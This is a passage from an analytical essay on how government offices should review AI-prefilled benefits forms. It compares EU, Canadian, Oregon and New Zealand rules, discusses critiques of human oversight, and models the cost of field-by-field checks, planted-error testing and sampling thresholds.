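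### Where an auto-populated benefits form falls

None of these foreign laws governs the American county office in the opening example. The table shows where the European Commission's draft and Canada's guidance would probably place four tasks if agencies in the EU and Canada used similar software.

| What the software does | EU AI Act | Canada's directive |
|---|---|---|
| Checks for blank required fields | Exempt | Not covered |
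| Reads gross pay from a payslip for a caseworker | Probably exempt | Probably covered |
| Flags an application for possible fraud | High-risk | Covered |
| Recommends approving or refusing the claim | High-risk | Covered |

The second row shows the biggest difference. The EU draft counts turning unstructured documents into structured data as a narrow procedural task. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* places systems within the directive's scope even if they only give an officer information for an administrative decision and the officer makes the final decision. Its examples include combining information from several sources and summarizing a client's information for an eligibility decision.

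Canada's approach fits the evidence better, because an officer may accept whatever software tells her. A system it covers doesn't automatically face heavy requirements, but the department has to work out the system's impact level, so someone must at least consider how much harm a wrong value could do.

The EU exemption depends mainly on what the software does, but even a narrow procedural task can cause harm when someone acts on a wrong value. If the software misreads a household's income of $1,240 as $1,740, the household may lose its food assistance. The draft may address this problem, because a procedural function linked to a high-risk system keeps its exemption only if it is truly separable and doesn't feed outputs that materially influence the individual case. An income figure that goes straight into an eligibility program seems to have that kind of influence.

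An agent such as Nava's form-filling assistant could count as high-risk or not. The draft describes a very similar system, which suggests support services and prefills applications using anonymized data. Because that system doesn't evaluate eligibility, it falls outside the high-risk uses and needs no exemption. But Nava's assistant works with identifiable clients, and some of its answers require inference. When it used a mailing address to answer "No" to "Homeless?", it may have settled a fact that affects what the client can receive. The European Commission also treats linked parts of an agent as one system if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose, so a provider can't claim the exemption by dividing an eligibility decision into small procedural steps.

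Canada's guide also has a gap because it excludes software that only automates calculations. That exclusion would seem to apply to software that converts two weeks' pay into monthly income. The multiplication is simple, but the software can apply the wrong rule, and reviewers tend to miss that kind of error.

Governments also disagree about how risky it is to use AI to flag applications. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation lists sorting applications by risk indicators as a lower-risk use that suits AI. The European Commission classes systems that flag benefits applications for possible fraud as high-risk, even when a person investigates each flagged application, because a flag can delay or suspend payment. Michigan's fraud findings, which began as routine mismatches in wage records, support the European view.

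In Oregon, the benefits form falls outside the low-risk category because it affects a person's rights and affects people outside the agency, so the state would expect a more detailed plan. But reading payslips is also text recognition, which the document gives as an example of work where sampling may be enough. An agency should classify the payslip reader by the decision that uses the income figure. Otherwise, it could end up checking only a sample of the figures that determine whether families get help.

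### The criticism that people can't do the job

The legal scholar Ben Green makes the broadest case against these rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies expect. The promise of oversight can also make a faulty system seem acceptable. For example, an agency that would never let a program cut off benefits on its own may buy the same program if a caseworker has to approve each result.

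Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green wants it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review the justification and evidence. This would shift the burden from caseworkers to the agency, which would have to prove that caseworkers can catch the algorithm's errors.

The experiments with forms support much of Green's argument, but their results vary more than it suggests. In the emissions experiment, people caught most of the misread digits but missed most of the misapplied rules. In the court trial, law students corrected most of their assistant's mistakes. People seem well able to check a number against a source beside it, but they often can't check a judgment about what belongs in a field. Official texts rarely distinguish between these two tasks.

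His remedy also requires too much work for the smallest uses. An agency shouldn't need a public review before software fills in a newsletter preference. For an income field, a reviewer could complete a test with a few hundred planted errors in less than an hour, at ten seconds per error, and the agency could reuse the results until the software or the form changed.

### Who is responsible for a signed form

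The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish made a related criticism in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argued that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure and so protect the technology and the company behind it, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both focused on the operators' errors, even though the automation had left the operators with confusing information or little time.

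A caseworker who approves prefilled forms is in a similar position. She didn't choose the software, can't see how it works and may have four minutes per application. If a wrong income figure gets through, her name is on the approval. Under Oregon's test, she would have to explicitly accept that the error is "on me". New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation holds the organization and the legally authorized decision-maker responsible, so responsibility at least extends to the people who set her workload.

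Applicants for American food assistance sign under penalty of perjury that their information is true, though they may have the least control over any software that fills in the form. They may be vouching for answers they first saw a minute earlier. If a household receives too much in benefits, the agency can demand repayment even when the agency made the mistake.

The best reply to Elish is that a named person has a reason to check, and there is some evidence for this. Laux and Ruschemeier cite *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), in which Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students simulated flight tasks with an automated aid. Students who were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying on the aid.

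Accountability probably helps most when the reviewer could have caught the error by looking. It can't give her knowledge she lacks or a document the software never retrieved. About a third of participants in the British tax experiment accepted the inflated figure at their own expense, and a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference in the emissions experiment. A named reviewer may also protect herself by rejecting too many values if her office blames her for accepting wrong ones but never notices when she rejects correct ones.

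People affected by a decision need someone to appeal to. If a wrong wage figure stops a woman's benefits, she needs a person who can look at her payslip and restore the payment. UK law guarantees this kind of appeal for significant automated decisions, and New Zealanders can use the Official Information Act 1982 to ask how an agency reached a decision about them.

But the person who hears the appeal doesn't have to be the one who signed the form. A new reviewer might be better, because she has no earlier approval to defend. An office could drop a useless approval step and have the same staff hear appeals by phone, as long as applicants can see which values the office used. Otherwise, applicants have to find the error without knowing where to look, as they did in Michigan.

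A fair division would hold the caseworker responsible for skipping a check she had the time and documents to make. The office should be responsible for errors she couldn't reasonably have caught, including those she missed because it gave her too little time.

### How well "scan and verify" would work

Oregon's instruction to "scan the output" for low-risk uses can mean looking for anything odd or comparing the output with its source. A hurried reviewer will only look for anything odd. She will catch an income of $12,400 for two weeks' work, but not $1,740 in place of $1,240, because both are ordinary amounts. To catch that error, she would have to check the payslip. Even reading every entry aloud against the original form caught at most about 60% of the errors at the Japanese transplant registry.

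The other half of the instruction, to verify facts that would cause harm if wrong, requires more work. If the reviewer compares each of those facts with its source, this is a targeted visual check. The document also recommends software that provides citations and traceable sources, which makes the comparison easier.

Suppose an agency processes 1,000 internal forms, each containing three facts that would cause harm if wrong, and the software gets 2% of those facts wrong. Half of the 60 errors are misread digits and half are misapplied rules. Checking every fact takes ten seconds each and costs $300 in total. At the detection rates from the emissions experiment, the reviewer finds about 34 of the errors. If she also wrongly changes 0.5% of the correct facts, she adds about 15 errors, leaving about 41. The review therefore costs about $16 for each net error removed, which is worth paying if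 a typical error wastes an hour of someone's time but not if it wastes five minutes.

She could honestly accept responsibility for all 1,000 forms and still be wrong about as many as 41 of them. The "it's on me" test measures her confidence, and most of the remaining errors are ones she had no reason to suspect or introduced herself. Relying on an existing sign-off saves effort where the stakes really are low, but it doesn't help find these errors, so the agency needs another way to learn its error rate.

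The sampling rule has the same weakness. The document defines human review as confirming that outputs are correct, but a sample can't confirm this for the outputs nobody checked. The rule also gives no sample size. If 1% of values are wrong and reviewers notice 70% of errors, a check of 50 values has about a 70% chance of finding no errors. An agency could take that result as proof that its text recognition works perfectly.

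Oregon could fix most of this by replacing "scan" with an instruction to compare each harmful fact with its source, and by requiring agencies to decide in advance how many values to sample and what to do if they find an error.

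## Grading the checks on one form

An office that applies the cost rule field by field will check some parts of a form closely and others not at all. Suppose it receives 10,000 applications for help with heating costs, and an AI fills in 12 fields on each. Every number in this table is an assumption, and a real office would need to use its own.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of fields the software gets wrong | 1% |
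| Loss from an error in one of six preferences, such as a newsletter | $1 |
| Loss from an error in one of four contact or identity fields, such as a phone number | $20 |
| Loss from an error in one of two payment fields, such as a bank account number | $300 |
| A glance at a field | 5 seconds, catches 60% of errors |
| Independent re-entry: the reviewer types the value from the document without seeing the software's answer | 20 seconds, catches 95% of errors |
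| Staff time | $36 an hour |
| Right values that reviewers spoil | None at first |

The 60% is close to the share of errors that reading aloud caught at the Japanese transplant registry. The 95% is on the high side, because retyping by a second operator caught 88% there. However, *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, lists two pharmacy studies in which independent checks caught 95%.

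Under graded checking, reviewers skip the preferences, glance at the contact fields and re-enter the payment fields.

| | No checking | A glance at every field | Graded checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors left in preferences | 600 | 240 | 600 |
| Errors left in contact fields | 400 | 160 | 160 |
| Errors left in payment fields | 200 | 80 | 10 |
| Loss from those errors | $68,600 | $27,440 | $6,800 |
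| Staff time | $0 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| **Total** | **$68,600** | **$33,440** | **$12,800** |

Graded checking takes 167 hours, as long as glancing at every field. Reviewers save 83 hours by skipping the preferences and use that time on the payment fields. Re-entering all 12 fields would take 667 hours and cost $27,430 in total, more than twice the total cost of graded checking.

Graded checking leaves 770 errors, while glancing at every field leaves 480. A manager who judged the two plans by the number of errors would choose glancing at every field, which costs $20,640 more.

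With these assumptions, a glance is worthwhile if an error would cost more than about $8, and re-entry is better than a glance if it would cost more than about $43. The office only has to decide whether the cost of an error in a field is below, between or above these two amounts.

### When the ranking changes

The next table keeps each plan the same and changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | No checking | A glance at every field | Graded checking |
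|---|---|---|---|
| None | $68,600 | $33,440 | $12,800 |
| The software gets 0.1% wrong | $6,860 | $8,744 | $6,680 |
| The software gets 5% wrong | $343,000 | $143,200 | $40,000 |
| A glance catches 30% of errors | $68,600 | $54,020 | $15,200 |
| Re-entry catches 70% of errors | $68,600 | $33,440 | $27,800 |
| Reviewers spoil 0.5% of right values at a glance and 0.05% when re-entering | $68,600 | $67,397 | $19,730 |

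Graded checking takes the same staff time as a glance at every field and leaves about a quarter as much loss, so it is better at any error rate. It costs more than no checking only when the software gets fewer than about 0.1% of fields wrong, but the cheapest check for a particular field may change well before the error rate falls that low.

| Field | Cheapest to skip | Cheapest to glance at | Cheapest to re-enter |
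|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences ($1) | Below 8.3% wrong | 8.3% to 43% | Above 43% |
| Contact and identity ($20) | Below 0.42% | 0.42% to 2.1% | Above 2.1% |
| Payment ($300) | Below 0.03% | 0.03% to 0.14% | Above 0.14% |

Published error rates for human typists cover most of this range. *Quantifying data entry errors* reports 3.9 errors per 1,000 entries in 6,730 Lithuanian school questionnaires, while Goldberg, Niemierko and Turchin (2008), in *Analysis of Data Errors in Clinical Research Databases*, found rates from 2.3% to 26.9% at a single medical center. At the Lithuanian rate, the contact fields aren't quite worth a glance. At 2.3% they are worth re-entering, and at 26.9% even the newsletter choice is worth a glance. An office that uses an error rate measured on someone else's documents could easily choose the wrong check.

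The ranking is less sensitive to the detection rates. For a glance at every field to rank above graded checking, a glance would have to catch about 94% of errors, or re-entry would have to catch fewer than about 61%.

Overcorrection has a much larger effect. If reviewers wrongly change 0.5% of the correct values they glance at, glancing at every field saves almost nothing compared with no checking. Most of the damage comes from 99 correct payment values that reviewers change. Glancing at the contact fields also stops being worthwhile once reviewers wrongly change more than about 0.35% of correct values. Skipping those fields would reduce the cost of graded checking from $19,730 to $18,570.

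### How clinical trials grade their fields

Clinical trials provide the clearest published examples of field-level review, because a few values in each patient's record decide whether a treatment seems to work. In its standard *Measuring Data Quality* (2024), the Society for Clinical Data Management tells trial teams to set acceptable error rates for critical variables and to document how and how often they check the data. In a 2026 trial protocol, *Comparative efficacy of 2 mL vs. 5 mL 0.375% ropivacaine*, staff check every value for the main outcomes against the original records, but only need to check 30% of the other values.

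Embleton-Thirsk, Deane and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial*, report the results of graded checks in a trial of an ovarian cancer drug. Staff checked the database against the paper forms, comparing key fields, such as the date of death, for all 486 patients and supporting fields for a sample of 25. If more than 0.5% of the supporting values had been wrong, they would have checked those fields for everyone.

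Embleton-Thirsk and colleagues found errors in 0.47% of key values and 0.18% of supporting values. They corrected these and spent 594 visit days on a separate check against hospital notes, but the trial's main conclusion did not change. They thought that so much checking was hard to justify.

However, the average of 0.47% hid a higher error rate in reports of serious adverse events, which contained 30 of the 36 errors in key fields. Those reports covered 571 events with six key fields each, so about 0.9% of the values were wrong, well above 0.5%. An office should likewise calculate its error rate separately for each kind of field.

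These accounts show that graded checking is practical, but none compares it with uniform checking of the same records. The savings in the heating example depend on its assumptions being correct.

### Grading a new form

The first step is to list who will use each value and for what. The NHS's *Make sure you need each question*, a guide for designers of British health services, recommends recording this in a "question protocol", along with how staff will check each answer and what they will do if it is wrong or missing. If nobody knows how the service will use an answer, the guide recommends finding out or removing the question, which would also remove the need for a check.

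The list can change which group a field belongs in. If the office uses the preferred language field to choose the language of its letters and the entry is wrong, an applicant may be unable to read a request for missing documents and lose the benefit. The field then belongs with the phone number, or perhaps with the payment fields, even though it looks like a preference.

The office then estimates the loss from an error, including the applicant's share. A rough figure is enough. If one person puts the cost of a wrong phone number at $15 and another at $35, both would choose a glance. Estimates on either side of $43 would lead to different choices, but a glance and re-entry cost about the same near that point, so a small misjudgment loses little money.

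When choosing a check, the office has to consider both the amount at stake and whether the check can detect the likely errors. Suppose half of the wrong payment values are closed bank accounts copied correctly from an old document. Neither a glance nor re-entry will catch those, and the cost of graded checking rises to $41,300. Asking each applicant a five-second question costs $500 for all 10,000 forms and, if it catches 80% of the closed accounts, prevents $24,000 in losses.

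Automatic rules can find some errors even in fields that nobody reviews. *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact* compared random checks of questionnaires with checks of entries that software had flagged. Reviewers found one wrong age among 800 random entries, but 11 among 416 flagged ones.

Instructions should name the exact items to compare. ISMP cites a simulation in which nurses doing a second check caught 15% of wrong-patient medication errors with a general checklist and 80% with one that prompted them to verify the patient's identity. "Compare the last four digits with the bank statement" is therefore a better instruction than "check the payment details".

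For fields that reviewers glance at, the screen should show the source beside the value. This saves searching, but it may not improve accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a screen that set out a task's requirements and the AI's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy.

For fields that reviewers re-enter, the screen should show the source and hide the software's value until they have typed their own. This may also avoid a problem in the emissions experiment, where people corrected fewer figures when they had to type the correction. Reviewers who re-enter a field type every value anyway, so accepting the software's answer saves no effort.

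Blank fields need a visible label, such as "not found in any document", because an empty box is easy to overlook. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, the researchers in the Accenture and MIT highlighting experiment also listed prompt text that the AI had left out of its answer. A form could similarly list any uploaded documents that supplied no values. If an applicant uploaded two bank statements and the software used only one, the reviewer would know to open the other.

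The office should also make sure it uses the value the reviewer approved. GovInsider's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, an opinion piece, points out that a good review gives no protection if a different version leaves the organization. If the software refreshes a field after approval, the form should mark that field as unchecked again.

Finally, the office needs a random sample of finished forms that includes the fields nobody checks. *Testing Production Data Capture Quality* (2012) describes a system that establishes the right answers for a sample separately from the normal checks, then scores the finished data against them. If the office also keeps the software's original values, it can use the same sample to identify the software's errors, the ones reviewers missed and the new ones reviewers introduced. Re-entering 300 values from each of the three groups would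 cost $180. But at an error rate of 1%, each set of 300 would contain only about three of the software's errors, far too few to measure what share the reviewers catch.

### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

Planted errors solve this problem because the office decides how many to plant. Asking reviewers how well they do is a poor substitute. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent and were often highly confident even when they missed defects that caused no visible failure.

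Airports have the most developed program of this kind. Software inserts images of weapons and bombs into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener reacts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets rules for these systems. Under the version in force in the UK in January 2023, airports may not warn screeners that a planted image is coming, but must tell them afterward whether they found or missed it. Airports must also keep the image library up to date and be able to store each screener's results for at least 12 months.

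In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. Screeners who found more planted images were also more likely to find real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle past them. But on average, screeners found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the planted images. A score on planted errors can therefore show who is better at checking but overstate the share of real errors people catch.

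An office can reduce this gap by copying mistakes found in its random sample, such as two weeks' pay entered as monthly income, instead of changing digits at random. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easiest images once screeners find close to 90%, since scores that high no longer distinguish good screeners from average ones. The airport's system couldn't measure false alarms properly. An office can measure them by including correct values that look strange and counting how many its reviewers change.

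Judging individuals takes many planted errors. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects skill rather than chance. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7 when the images were hard enough. They recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for anyone, and reaching that level took 214 images on average.

If five reviewers shared the heating applications, each would check 12,000 fields. Planting 100 errors for each reviewer would cost about $50 in staff time in total and affect fewer than 1% of the fields, compared with 2.9% of bags at the airport. A reviewer who caught 60 of the 100 would probably have a true detection rate between 50% and 70%. The office could average all five results to estimate how well the check works, but it shouldn't discipline anyone based on their individual result.

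The main danger is that a planted error could reach a real payment. In airport screening, the software reveals the planted image once the screener responds, and the screener then inspects the bag again without it. Form software could likewise restore the right value and prompt the reviewer to check the field again.

An organization can also send planted errors through its whole process. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) said that analysts in nearly every American crime laboratory knew which cases were tests, and that it had begun mixing disguised tests with real evidence. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hund, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the center submitted 973 disguised tests from 2015 to 2018. Analysts completed 901 and recognized only 51 as tests. A benefits office could submit invented applications, which would also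 test how it scans documents and assigns cases. The ICO's *Human review* suggests a similar method, which it calls "mystery shopping".

An office should report the detection rate and the overcorrection rate separately, because a single accuracy score can hide missed errors. Paluck, Thompson and Dumontet (1995), in *Pharmacy Technician Unit Dose Certification Program*, describe a Canadian hospital that let technicians check one another's work after a test with three or four planted errors in each of six wards' medication trays. Technicians had to be 99.8% accurate across all items, including those without errors. On 10,000 items with 20 planted errors, a technician who approved every item would miss all the errors and still score 99.8%.

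### When to tighten a check

The office should measure everything again when it changes models, even if the new model's accuracy looks the same. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. The office should also measure again when it adds a new kind of document, since a model that reads typed bank statements well may fail on photographs of them. Until it has a fresh sample, it should use a stricter check on the affected fields.

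A new use for the data can raise the loss from each error without changing the error rate. Suppose the agency starts sending login codes to the applicant's phone, and anyone with a code can change her bank details. An error in the phone number might then cost $300 instead of $20, so reviewers should re-enter the number. The team that adds the use may not know that nobody has checked the field closely, so the list of uses should name someone whom other teams must tell about new uses.

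If software submits the form itself, the check has to come before any step the office can't undo. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they work, because an agent's mistakes can be serious or irreversible and reviewing its output won't reliably catch them. On a heating application, the agent could stop before submitting new bank details and wait for a person to re-enter them.

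A measured error rate can also trigger a stricter check. In *Incidence, risk factors and risk prediction of hospital-acquired suspected adverse drug reactions*, a study of Ugandan hospital patients, the researchers re-extracted and re-entered the data from 10% of their 762 forms. If the result didn't rule out an error rate of 10%, the lead researcher would recheck the important fields on all 762.

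For the contact fields on the heating form, the equivalent limit is an error rate of 2.1%. Above that, re-entering the values is cheaper than glancing at them. Three errors in a sample of 300 wouldn't rule out a rate above the limit, because the true rate could be as high as 2.9%, but ten errors in 1,000 would. Checking another 700 values costs $140, while re-entering every contact field unnecessarily would waste $3,200, so the office should enlarge the sample before it tightens the check. For payment fields, it should tighten the check first and investigate afterward.

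Under the plan in *PRECISE*, a trial of pregabalin for leg pain, if staff find too many errors in a 10% sample, they draw another 10% and lower the error limit by one percentage point, repeating this until a sample passes. The falling limit makes it harder to pass by luck, but staff still won't have compared the unsampled records with their source. If a sample of payment fields fails, reviewers should check every payment field.

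It isn't clear how often an office should repeat these tests if nothing seems to have changed. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) raises the same question about the EU AI Act but doesn't answer it. Testing a small sample each month is a reasonable precaution because suppliers may update a model without telling the office.

### What justifies a lighter check

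An office should switch to a lighter check only if it has tested that check on the same work. *Technicians checking technicians* describes a study in which pharmacists and technicians both checked 10,608 syringes. The technicians missed 17 errors and the pharmacists missed 14. If each group caught the errors the other missed, there were about 100 known errors, of which the technicians caught 83 and the pharmacists 86. The technicians also flagged 70 syringes that were within the permitted limits, so the lighter check might have created some extra work. Minnesota's pharmacy board then let the technicians do the checking, subject to random monthly audits.

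A few weeks of low error rates aren't enough to justify dropping a check. *The data management of a phase III efficacy trial* describes a vaccine trial in the Philippines where the team considered dropping double entry after a year because errors were so minor. The team found that error rates had taken six to seven months to settle and varied considerably between types of form, and it decided to keep double entry.

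Loosening the check on payment fields would require especially strong evidence and save little. A glance is cheaper than re-entry only if fewer than 0.14% of the values are wrong. To show this with 95% confidence, the office would have to re-enter about 2,200 randomly chosen values, at a cost of about $440, and find no errors. If the true rate were 0.1%, switching to a glance would save $900 per 10,000 applications. The contact fields are a better place to save time, because the office can stop checking them once the error rate is below 0.42%.

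### Is grading worth it for a small form?

Grading a form field by field may cost more than it saves if few people use the form. In the heating example, graded checking saves about $2.06 per application compared with a glance at every field. If the grading takes a staff member a full day, which costs $288, the office needs about 140 applications to recover the money.

But re-entering only the two payment fields, while still glancing at the other ten, saves $1.80 of the $2.06. If identifying those fields takes ten minutes and costs $6, the office recovers that cost after four applications. A small office can re-enter only the values that send money somewhere, could injure someone or could trigger something it can't reverse.

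Once a larger office has graded a bank account number for one form, it can also apply that grade wherever it uses the number in the same way. It may not have to design its own worksheet, because Southwark Council's *Drupal Forms User Guide* includes a spreadsheet for listing a form's questions, and the office could add columns for the loss and the check.

Planted errors are harder to justify at this scale. An office with 100 heating applications a year would expect only about two wrong payment values, so planting 100 more to measure how many one clerk catches would be out of proportion. The office should instead re-enter the bank details and ask applicants to confirm that the account is still open.
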